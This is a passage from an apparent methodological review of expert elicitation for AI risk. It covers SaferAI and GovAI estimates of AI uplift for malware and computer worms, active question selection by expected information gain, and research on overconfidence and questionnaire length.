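The discussion round is meant to let experts share evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way, not to produce a consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure.

Discussion can also make experts less sure of themselves. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes a workshop on risks to bays in New Zealand. After the workshop, the experts' answers were more consistent and their ranges were wider. The researchers regard this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence. That is plausible, since most experts' ranges start out too narrow, but comparing ranges before and after a workshop can't show that the wider ones contain the true value more often.

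SaferAI's own pilot shows both how discussion can help experts and how it can mislead them. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malware. They told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. For each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts then estimated the chance of success if the group had an AI that could solve that task but none harder.

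Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were being asked. The workshop lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes for each task, with seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise the estimate. The experts worked in two separate groups, which received the same information.

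On the easiest task, one member of Group B first answered 75%, while the other two answered 25% and 25.5%. After five minutes of discussion, the first expert changed their answer to 30%. Most likely, this expert had misread the question and the discussion corrected the mistake.

The fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, went differently. Five people's estimates are available for it:

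| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Members of each group came closer to agreeing with one another, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A had concluded that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such a hard problem would help them a lot. Group B had concluded that competition puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI.

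Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who had seen only one of these groups would have been tempted to take its agreement as a sign of reliability. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the mean of all five final answers is 48%, which is not close to what either group believed. The more useful finding is that the groups disagreed about whether success at puzzles carries over to real attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle that question.

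According to the pilot's summary, the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to increase their estimate each time. Others wanted to know how well the victim was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or had done so once. Different assumptions about these details could account for much of the spread in estimates.

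### How the nine experts answered

In the larger ransomware study, SaferAI checked whether its nine experts were less certain when they disagreed with the others, because it could not check whether they were calibrated. For each expert, it calculated the correlation, across estimates, between the width of the expert's range and the distance from their best guess to the group's average. The reasoning is that people who disagree with equally well-informed colleagues should allow for the possibility that they themselves are wrong. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

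A high correlation doesn't make an expert calibrated. Suppose the true chance of success is 60%. Eight experts give ranges between 30% and 40%, and the ninth gives a range from 55% to 65%. The eight look sensible because they are confident and close to the group, while the ninth looks overconfident despite giving the only range that contains the true value. SaferAI acknowledges that the whole panel might be far from the true values, and the pilot showed how easily people can come to agree after talking to each other.

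The measure also doesn't account for how confident each expert was in their range, so someone who is 60% sure of a narrow range counts as more certain than someone who is 95% sure of a slightly wider one. Units could distort it too, because widths and distances are both much larger for damage in dollars than for probabilities. If the calculation pooled the two, this alone would push the correlation up. Narrow ranges aren't a good sign of knowledge in any case. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which describes another use of the IDEA protocol, cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

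The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of the growth probably reflects real uncertainty about how much a very capable AI would help criminals. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 60% probability can rise by two-thirds at most, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. The steady disagreement about probabilities may therefore be a poor measure of how well the experts understood them. Because the four factors are multiplied together, a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers becomes a tenfold disagreement about the total damage.

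Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. The first looks like a slip, which people make more often when they are tired. The second could also be a slip, or the expert may have concluded that the benchmark has no bearing on that factor, which is roughly what Group B thought in the pilot. The expert's written reason is the best way to tell, so it is worth collecting even though it adds work.

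### Many narrow questions or one direct one

Halstead and Righetti, of the non-profit research centre GovAI, also divided a cyber risk into parts in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), but they asked people directly about the outcome as well. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that the WannaCry worm did about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and that NotPetya did about $10 billion in the same year.

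They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Eight specialists and 13 superforecasters responded in the first wave. All 13 superforecasters answered again in the second wave, but only four of the specialists did. Everyone received a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and respondents did not discuss the questions with each other. The questions compared a situation where AI does not improve any further with one where it enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to produce the powerful kind of exploit that such a worm needs.

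In the direct questions, experts estimated the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and the total expected damage from worms that destroy or encrypt data. With the more capable AI, the median probability roughly tripled, and the median expected damage rose between twofold and fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

For the decomposed estimate, Halstead and Righetti sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Respondents judged how likely each class was to be able to launch such a worm, and how likely it was that someone in the class would be willing to. The product of the two is pᵢ, the chance of an attack from class i, and the chance of at least one attack is

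1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), multiplying over the five classes.

If three classes each have a 10% chance and the other two have none, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This formula treats the classes as independent, although a leaked exploit would help several of them at once. Halstead and Righetti then multiplied the result by their own damage figure. Under this model, the more capable AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage.

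Both methods therefore suggest an increase of billions of dollars, and their agreement is somewhat reassuring. However, the model covers only the first major attack of the year, while the direct question covers all of them. The same people also answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing, so any misconception they shared would have affected both estimates.

One reason to ask narrow questions is that people can answer them better. A specialist may know a lot about how often intruders get past a company's defences but have no feeling for worldwide losses. Narrow questions also show where people disagree. Halstead and Righetti's respondents broadly agreed about the size of the risk, but they disagreed sharply about whether states would be willing to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Asking directly about the size of the risk would have hidden these disagreements,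 which are a clue to what to research next.

But every extra question adds another error. Suppose that people's answers to narrow questions are typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product of four answers is typically wrong by a factor of four, and the product of ten by a factor of nine. Four narrow questions are then worth asking only if a direct answer would be off by more than a factor of four. If the errors all go in the same direction, because everyone overestimates what AI can do for criminals, the product of four answers is wrong by a factor of 16, and the product of ten by a factor of about a thousand.

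Halstead and Righetti cite mixed evidence on whether breaking a question into parts improves accuracy. It has in some studies, but in forecasting generally, simple models do as well as complicated ones or better, especially when data are sparse. More parts also give the modeller more choices to get wrong. In retrospect, for example, Halstead and Righetti would have made the number of attackers a separate factor, because the chance that at least one member of a class is willing depends on how many members it has. A direct question avoids such mistakes and lets experts allow for routes to harm the modeller never thought of. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants worried that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy, and suggested that many current models work best as lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

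Asking an expert a few narrow questions plus a direct one looks like the best use of their time. The direct question takes a few minutes, and a large gap between the expert's answer to it and the model's estimate from the narrow questions would show that the model leaves something out or the expert has overlooked something. SaferAI's 50 estimates per round are harder to justify, unless someone uses the detail to decide which defences to strengthen or which step to test.

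### Checking parts of a risk model

Nobody can score most of these answers for accuracy. In one of Halstead and Righetti's two situations, AI stopped improving, which did not happen. The other depended on a test result that they think no publicly available model has yet achieved. Jackson and colleagues do, however, recommend several partial checks.

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and measures how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. When the model is a simple product, doubling any factor doubles the total, so the factors the experts are least sure of matter most. SaferAI found that, across its nine scenarios, fixing any one of the four main factors left most of the uncertainty in place.

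Another check tests whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts' answers go into the model. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. When factors are multiplied together, this means comparing logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success by 40%, the number of attackers accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. If the order stays the same across experts, a decision-maker can be more confident about which factor to tackle first, even when the total is very uncertain.

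Both methods are useful for testing whether a model is stable, but a stable model can still be wrong. A panel that overestimated every factor by the same proportion would easily pass both tests.

Testing a single component against evidence is more demanding. In an uplift trial, researchers give only some participants access to an AI and compare how many in each group complete a task. They could then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. The disagreement in SaferAI's pilot was large enough to make this practical in principle. With about 30 independent attempts, researchers could usually tell a success rate of 33% from one of 58%.

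It is difficult to make the attempts realistic. SaferAI notes that such trials are expensive, that nobody can run one with a hostile state's best hackers, and that they can only test AI systems that already exist. Jackson and colleagues add that it is getting harder to establish a baseline for what attackers achieve without AI. Even so, a trial of one important step would probably do more to settle the argument between Groups A and B than another round of estimates.

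Analysts can also compare a model's output with recorded losses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the yearly figures show no change, which would be a clear reason to review the model. But the loss figures are poor. One dataset puts the damage from SoBig and MyDoom, two worms of the early 2000s, at $65 billion and $67 billion, and Halstead and Righetti consider both numbers far too high. Losses could also stay flat because companies had improved their defences, a change that SaferAI left out of its scenarios.

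Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would be able to give hackers the help described in their second situation. The median specialist said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, because no version without strong safeguards is publicly available. But they find it hard to rule out that a version without those safeguards would meet it, and they now regard both forecasts as conservative.

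## Choosing the next question by how much its answer should teach

SaferAI asked all nine of its experts the same list of questions twice. In active elicitation, the analyst instead looks at the answers so far and chooses the next question that is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The approach is most attractive when there are far more possible questions than anyone could answer.

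### The loop and the score

Active elicitation needs a model of the unknown, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world. It also needs a model of the expert, which gives the probability of each possible answer in each of those states. Software uses both models to score each possible next question by how informative its answer should be, then asks the expert the highest-scoring one. After each answer, the software updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and scores the remaining questions again. Researchers usually stop after a fixed number of questions. An analyst paying for the expert's time could instead stop once no remaining question is worth its cost.

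The usual score is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer should bring, where uncertainty means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. If θ is the unknown and a is a possible answer to question q, then

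EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σₐ p(a) H(θ | a).

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is.

Suppose a breach has two equally likely explanations, and an expert picks the right one 90% of the time. Whichever one the expert picks, the analyst will then be 90% sure of it. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. An expert who is right 60% of the time leaves 0.97 bits, a gain of only 0.03 bits. Even if their errors were independent, it would take at least 19 experts of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

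The expected gain also depends on what the analyst already believes. If the analyst gives one explanation a 99% probability, the expected gain from asking the better expert is only 0.025 bits, because the answer will probably confirm that explanation. This is a problem in safety work, where the unlikely explanation is often the one that matters. An answer pointing to it would raise its probability from 1% to about 8%, which could easily change a decision. Expected information gain doesn't measure what is at stake, so an analyst with a particular decision in mind may do better to score questions by how likely their answers are to change it.

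The same quantity can also be written as H(a) minus the average of H(a | θ), which is the uncertainty about the expert's answer minus the part that would remain even if the analyst knew the truth. Asking about whatever seems most uncertain can therefore be a mistake. If the expert is guessing, the answer is hard to predict, but the analyst learns nothing about the truth from it.

Analysts can use the score to divide up the experts' time in a risk model that multiplies factors together. Suppose the uncertainties about four independent factors are normally distributed on a natural-log scale, with standard deviations of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. An answer that halves the first standard deviation removes 47% of the variance in the log of the product, a gain of 0.46 bits, while one that halves the last removes 4%, a gain of 0.03 bits. The experts should spend most of their time on the first factor,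 unless they know little about it.

### Two myeloma specialists and 2,016 questions

Doctors would like to predict from a patient's genes which cancer drugs will work, but they have data on far more genes than patients. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) proposed improving predictions in such cases by querying an expert step by step. Sundin, Peltola and colleagues then tried the idea on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (2017). They had 3,032 genetic features and responses to 12 drugs for cell samples from 51 patients. With about 60 times as many features as patients, some features will match the drug responses by chance, and a specialist may be able to tell which matches are plausible.

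The respondents were two specialists, a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate. They filled in a form covering 2,016 pairs, formed from 168 of the features and all 12 drugs. For each pair, they could say whether the feature was relevant to the drug's effect and, if so, whether it went with a stronger or a weaker response. They were told to answer from memory. Sundin and colleagues then replayed the recorded answers in different orders to see how quickly the predictions improved.

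Their model of the unknown was a regression in which each feature either has no effect on a drug's response or has an effect of uncertain size. Their model of the expert assumed that an answer is right with some probability π, which they initially put at about 90%. To score a pair, the software considered each answer the expert might give and recalculated the predicted drug response for every patient:

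score = E_f [ Σₙ KL( p(y | xₙ, D, f) ‖ p(y | xₙ, D) ) ].

Here f is the possible answer, D is the data and all earlier answers, xₙ is patient n's genetic features, and y is the response to the drug. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new prediction differs from the old one. Its average over the possible answers is the expected information gain about y. The ranking therefore places questions that should change predictions for patients above questions that would only settle details of the regression.

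Sundin and colleagues compared this ranking with random order and with a method that learned which questions the expert could probably answer.

| | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers, out of 2,016 | 1,771 | 1,563 |
| Prediction error without the expert | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Prediction error with all the answers | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions needed for half the improvement: | | |
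| – in random order | 1,139 | 1,228 |
| – ranked by expected information gain | 496 | 43 |
| – ranked by the chance of an answer | 191 | 562 |

The senior researcher's answers improved the predictions for all 12 drugs. On average across the two experts, ranking questions by expected information gain achieved half the improvement with 23% as many questions as random order. For the doctoral candidate, ranking needed only 43 questions to achieve half the improvement, but the full improvement was a reduction in error of only 0.01.

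A later version of the work, *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge* (Sundin, Peltola and colleagues, 2018), reports that active selection cut the expert's workload to about 11% of what a baseline approach required. It added a second test, on predicting cholesterol and other blood fats from genetic variants. Martinelli (2023) reproduces the details in *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for health*. This test used a simulated expert, whose answers came from an analysis of 24,925 people. The simulated expert considered the variant relevant in only 109 of the 12,428 possible questions. Asking 1,000 questions in random order would reach about nine of those, and in the test random ordering found hardly anything useful. With all the answers, the model explained about 3.2% of the variation between people, up from 1.8%.

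Random order is a weak baseline when most of the questions are useless, and a competent analyst would have crossed out most of these 2,016 before the interview. The two myeloma specialists said that an answer about one drug applied to every drug in the same group. There were four groups, so the form contained at most 672 separate judgements. Grouping the drugs would have shortened it by two-thirds, whatever order the questions were asked in. SaferAI had already limited its questions to steps that an attacker must complete, so active selection would probably have saved its experts a smaller share of their time.

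### Asking what causes what

A fairer comparison is with a list of good questions that the analyst draws up in advance. The tests in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) include such a list. In this method, an expert considers pairs of variables, such as two proteins in a cell, and says whether the first directly affects the second, the second directly affects the first, or there is no direct link. All the experts in the tests were simulated.

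The method starts with a large set of candidate diagrams of what causes what, generated from data. Each answer raises the weight of the diagrams that agree with it and lowers the weight of the rest. The best next question is one for which the diagrams give confident but conflicting predictions of the expert's answer. Calculating the gain over all possible diagrams is impractical because their number grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Bonilla and colleagues instead use the second form of the formula, which requires only the probabilities of the three possible answers.

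One test was to reconstruct a published network of 17 links among 11 proteins, starting from 853 measurements. After 40 answers, the number of missing, extra or reversed links had fallen by about 14. But 40 questions are enough to cover nearly three-quarters of the 55 possible pairs, and the simulated expert's answers came from the same published network used to mark the result. The test gives evidence of how efficiently the method uses good answers, but not of whether biologists would give them.

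A harder test used 50 genes and simulated answers based on experiments that had switched genes off. The fixed list contained the questions with the highest expected information gain at the start. It did about as well as the adaptive method when there were few questions, but then stopped improving, and the adaptive method was clearly ahead by 100 questions. One likely reason is that a fixed list keeps asking about things that earlier answers have made obvious. For example, the diagrams do not allow loops, so if A affects B and B affects C, C cannot affect A. Always asking about the most uncertain link did worse as the number of questions grew.

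Bonilla and colleagues also simulated experts who did not match their assumptions. Some were more reliable on certain pairs than on others, some favoured one direction, some often declined to answer, and some were much noisier than expected. Active selection still did at least as well as the alternatives. This is encouraging, but real panels often have both correlated errors and systematically miscalibrated experts, which Bonilla and colleagues leave to future work.

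### Choosing whom to ask

The same score can help to choose respondents, and the best person to ask next may be less accurate than the people already on the panel. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time has favoured one of two explanations that were equally likely beforehand. A second expert with the same record, who relies on the same sources and always agrees with the first, would add nothing. An expert who is right only 75% of the time but makes independent errors would add 0.07 bits of information.

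Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, choose both questions and respondents. They used recorded answers from three opinion surveys, so the respondents were real people but not specialists. In each round, a language model estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about everyone's answers to a separate set of target questions. A second model groups people by their demographic details and earlier answers, and the chosen question goes to the person at the centre of each group. The second model then predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the method treats these predictions as real answers in the next round.

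Ding and colleagues trained the models on people from the American South and tested them on people from the West. On a US election survey, with 10% of the respondents questioned in each round, their method was 17.1% more accurate than the best competitor after one question and 12.6% more accurate after four, in relative terms. Filling in the missing answers contributed more than choosing the questions did.

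The scoring accounts for only the next question, so it could miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Ding and colleagues tried simulating the remaining rounds before choosing each question. With 10% of the respondents questioned, accuracy after four rounds was 48.5% with this planning and 48.8% without it, so the planning did not seem worth the extra computation.

The whole method seems harder to use on an expert panel. A survey has thousands of respondents, many of whom resemble each other, while SaferAI had nine. Predicting the answers of experts who were not asked would also be risky, because a specialist's dissent is valuable precisely when colleagues with a similar background would have answered differently. A more modest idea, sending each question to the experts who know most about it, would work with a small panel. A malware specialist, for example, would not have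 to estimate how many criminal groups exist.

### When a fixed questionnaire does better

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, show that much depends on having the right model of the respondent. They started with profiles of 2,058 real Americans and had a language model estimate how each "persona" would answer 91 survey questions about values. The method assumes that a new respondent behaves like one of the personas, and each answer raises the probability of the personas who were likely to give it. It aims to predict the respondent's answers to five target questions after asking some of the other 86.

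Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated people, whose answers came from the personas themselves, and on the recorded answers of 17,692 people in an international survey of values. None of the respondents were answering as specialists. The results are average logarithmic scores, for which lower is better:

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, random order | 1.115 | 1.097 | 1.074 | 1.034 | 1.006 |
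| Simulated people, fixed list | 1.104 | 1.094 | 1.074 | 1.029 | 1.006 |
| Simulated people, adaptive | 1.089 | 1.068 | 1.043 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
| Real people, random order | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Real people, fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Real people, adaptive | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Ten adaptive questions were more useful than 20 random ones when the people were simulated and the model was correct by construction. With real people, adaptive choice was best for the first ten questions, but a fixed list of well-chosen questions was better by the fifteenth. After 50 questions, adaptive choice was barely distinguishable from random order.

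With the fixed list, predictions of real people's answers were also more accurate after 20 questions than after all 86. If the model had been correct, extra answers could not have made its predictions worse on average, so this decline is evidence that the model was wrong. Wang and colleagues think the adaptive method settles too early on the wrong group of personas, then uses its remaining questions to distinguish between members of that group. A fixed list covers more topics, and its questions don't depend on the early answers.

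Treating respondents as more predictable than they were gave much worse results. In another test on real people, Wang and colleagues replaced each persona's probabilities with its single most likely answer, which they assumed was right 90% of the time. With a fixed list of questions, the score worsened from 1.03 after five questions to 1.42 after 50. Giving each of the four possible answers a 25% probability, without asking any questions, would have scored 1.39.

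### Wrong models, question order and noise

A wrong model of the expert can make active selection worse than random questions. Suppose an analyst has to judge 20 yes-or-no statements, ten about malware and ten about criminals' finances. The analyst starts at 50% for each and can ask an expert about ten of them. If the analyst assumes that the expert is right 90% of the time about malware and 60% about finances, expected information gain will select all ten malware questions. These are the average Brier scores over the 20 statements if that assumption is correct, and if the expert's strengths are really the other way round:

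| | Assumption correct | Strengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions by expected information gain | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Ten random questions, five on each subject | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| No questions | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the strengths are reversed, the analyst is 90% sure of ten answers that are right only 60% of the time, and would have done better to ask nothing. Random questions do less harm because half of them are in the subject the expert knows well. Active selection favours questions the analyst expects the expert to answer reliably, so it also tends to pick those where the analyst has overestimated the expert.

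The order of the questions can also change the answers. All of these methods assume that an answer depends on the question and the state of the world (or the persona), and not on earlier questions. The anchoring in O'Hagan's census exercise is a counterexample. Replaying recorded answers, as Sundin and colleagues and Ding and colleagues did, cannot reveal this problem, because the recorded answers stay the same in any order. In a live adaptive interview, two experts would see different questions in different orders, and the analyst could mistake an order effect for a real disagreement. Asking every expert the same few questions first, and repeating one of them at the end, would give some warning of order effects.

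Noise matters more when each question depends on the previous answer. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one of 16 possibilities if every answer is correct. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, all four will be correct only 66% of the time, but a procedure that ignored the noise would always give its result a probability of 100%. Allowing for noise solves this problem if the assumed level is about right and the errors are independent. Suppose three experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on one of two equally likely explanations. Treating their errors as independent gives that explanation a probability of 99.9%, but if all three relied on the same report, the correct probability would be closer to 90%.

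The stopping rule has the same weakness. Once the model has little uncertainty left, rightly or wrongly, every remaining question has a low expected gain, and the procedure stops. Saving a few randomly chosen questions for the end would be a precaution that takes little effort, because a run of answers to which the model had assigned low probability would show that something was wrong.

### What an expert believes and what is true

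Active elicitation can be used to learn about the world or to learn what an expert thinks. Mikkola and colleagues address the second use, and their ideal method would accurately reproduce the expert's knowledge as a probability distribution. Active selection of questions does not, on its own, correct miscalibration. If an expert believes that an attack has a 5% chance of success when the true figure is 30%, well-chosen questions could establish the expert's estimate in three answers instead of ten, but they would not bring it closer to 30%.

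Learning about the world requires a further assumption about how the expert's answers relate to the truth. Bonilla and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, their method converges on the true diagram, or at least on a group of diagrams that the data cannot tell apart. The proof assumes that, for every pair, the expert is more likely to give the correct answer than either of the wrong ones. If the expert holds a firm but mistaken view about a pair, repeating the question would keep raising the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

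The myeloma study had some protection against this because the patients' drug responses were known. The software could revise π, the expert's assumed reliability, according to how well the answers fitted the patient data. Sundin and colleagues could also check the predictions for each patient using a model built without that patient's data. The check was imperfect, since both specialists had seen the data before, but it is good evidence that the senior researcher's answers contained real information about the drugs.

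An analyst asking about an unprecedented attack has no such data, so π would stay close to the analyst's initial assumption. The analyst could instead start with test questions and use the answers to estimate how reliable each expert is on each kind of question, before letting the software choose among the target questions. This would take up some of the time that active selection saves, and each expert's reliability would still have to carry over to the target questions. Expected information gain can also help analysts pick questions that will resolve soon and for which rival theories predict different answers. Forecasters have applied this idea to views on AI risk.

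## How question difficulty and respondents' effort change the answers

Active elicitation picks questions partly by how reliable the expert's answers are likely to be. That reliability changes with the difficulty of the question and how much effort the expert is still willing to make. Psychologists and survey researchers have run many experiments on both, but few of the participants were specialists in the subject of the questions.

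### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

In the standard experiment, people answer questions with two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They then state the probability that they chose correctly, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about three-quarters right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

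In that study, a question counted as hard if many of the participants got it wrong, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided the problem by fixing the difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two populations, distances or dates, and they assumed a question was harder when its two numbers were closer together. The assumption worked well, since participants got 81% of the easier half right and 58% of the harder half.

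Twelve participants had no training. Another 15 had earlier answered at least 600 practice questions, with feedback on their calibration after every 200. The remaining eight, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence. They were experts on probability judgements rather than on geography or history.

| | Untrained | Trained | Probability experts |
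|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus correct answers | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers given as certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of "certain" answers that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the rise in average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones, divided by the rise in the share of correct answers. The ideal is 1. With a sensitivity of 0.37, a person whose share of correct answers rises by 24 percentage points becomes only about 9 points more confident.

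The probability experts had evidently learned to lower their confidence, and all eight were underconfident overall. They were less good at telling which answers deserved lower confidence, though still better at it than the other groups. The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect that this was partly luck, because the test was about as hard as the questions the group had practised on. They estimate that the trained group would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where it got 63% right, compared with 78% for the untrained group and 58% for the probability experts.

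### How much of the effect is noise

Even people whose private beliefs were perfectly calibrated would show part of this pattern if they reported those beliefs a little carelessly. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 hard questions and an 80% chance on each of 100 easy ones, and knows which are which. On a quarter of the questions in each set, the expert mistakenly writes down the other set's figure. Average confidence is then 65% on the hard questions and 75% on the easy ones, so the expert looks overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

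If the same answers are grouped by stated confidence instead, the most confident ones, marked 80%, are right 75% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show either bias, depending on how they were analysed. A model of true beliefs plus random error produced both results.

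Luck adds to the effect. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a lucky guess makes a test look easier and the person look less overconfident. If someone averages 75% confidence on each of two equally difficult 20-question tests, and gets 14 right on the first and 16 on the second, the first test looks harder and the person looks overconfident on it.

Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the hard-easy effect appears whenever average confidence varies less between tests than the success rate does. This is nearly always the case, because each answer is either right or wrong, while confidence stays between 50% and 100%. Even someone whose stated probability matched their true chance of success on every question would almost always show the effect. Finding it in a panel is therefore not evidence that the members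 are biased.

The choice of questions also matters, because people who write quizzes like surprising answers. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 results from questions that researchers had picked with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points for the picked questions and 1 point for the random ones. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because among sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still 10 points for picked questions and 5 for random ones.

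Juslin and colleagues then used 17 sets of random questions from their own laboratory to estimate how much of the hard-easy effect was real. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the share of correct answers, a slope of −0.63. They corrected for luck, by using separate questions to measure difficulty and overconfidence, and for noise at the ends of the scale, where someone who is certain can only err downwards. The slope shrank to −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.07). They call the remaining effect modest, which is fair for the central estimate, but the interval also includes a slope three-quarters as steep as the original.

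Luck can't explain much of the 1980 result, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff fixed the difficulty beforehand and used 250 questions in each half. The untrained group's sensitivity of 0.37 is equivalent to a slope of −0.63, and the probability experts' sensitivity of 0.60 to a slope of −0.40. Juslin and colleagues attribute about 0.22 of the slope in their own data to noise at the ends of the scale. If noise contributed as much for the earlier participants, a slope of about −0.4 would remain for the untrained group and −0.2 for the experts. This rough calculation suggests that people really do adjust too little for difficulty.

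The size of the remaining effect matters for analysts who weight experts by their answers to test questions. Suppose the experts get 80% of the test questions right but would get 60% of the target questions right. They would be 4 points more overconfident on the targets than on the test with a slope of −0.20, and 13 points more overconfident with the uncorrected slope. Matching the difficulty of the two sets would avoid the problem, but an analyst who doesn't know the answers to the targets can only guess how difficult they are.

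### What survives, and what specialists do

Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains even with properly chosen questions. It is most persistent when people give ranges, as most risk panels ask them to. Juslin and colleagues accept that ranges produce more overconfidence than two-choice questions, but attribute the difference mostly to noise and slightly to anchoring. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy likewise find that excessive certainty is more persistent than people's tendency to overestimate how well they did or how they compare with others.

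A range that is too narrow misses the true value just as often whether noise or bias made it too narrow. The remedy depends on the cause, because averaging several experts' answers reduces independent noise but not a bias they share.

These results come from general-knowledge questions, and Juslin and colleagues excluded studies in which participants had extensive professional experience of the subject. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* provides some evidence on specialists in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The specialists were less overconfident than non-experts. They were more confident than non-experts when they were right, but also at least as confident when they were wrong. A decision-maker therefore can't rely on specialists to express doubt when they are mistaken.

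The cyber panel's members disagreed more on harder tasks, which may mean they found those tasks more difficult. But there are no true answers to check whether they lowered their confidence enough.

### Long questionnaires

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people invited to a web survey that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and randomised the order of the question blocks. Otherwise, later questions might have received worse answers simply because they were harder. People answered questions near the end more quickly, wrote less and gave more uniform answers. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), summarising earlier research, note that they also skipped more of these questions.

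The stated length also affected whether people took part. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that in the survey, which was open to volunteers in Croatia, 75% started when the stated length was 10 minutes, 65% when it was 20 and 62% when it was 30.

Uniform answers are a particular risk when experts give many probabilities in a row. A tired expert who writes 10% for every event could still pass a calibration check if about 10% of the events happen.

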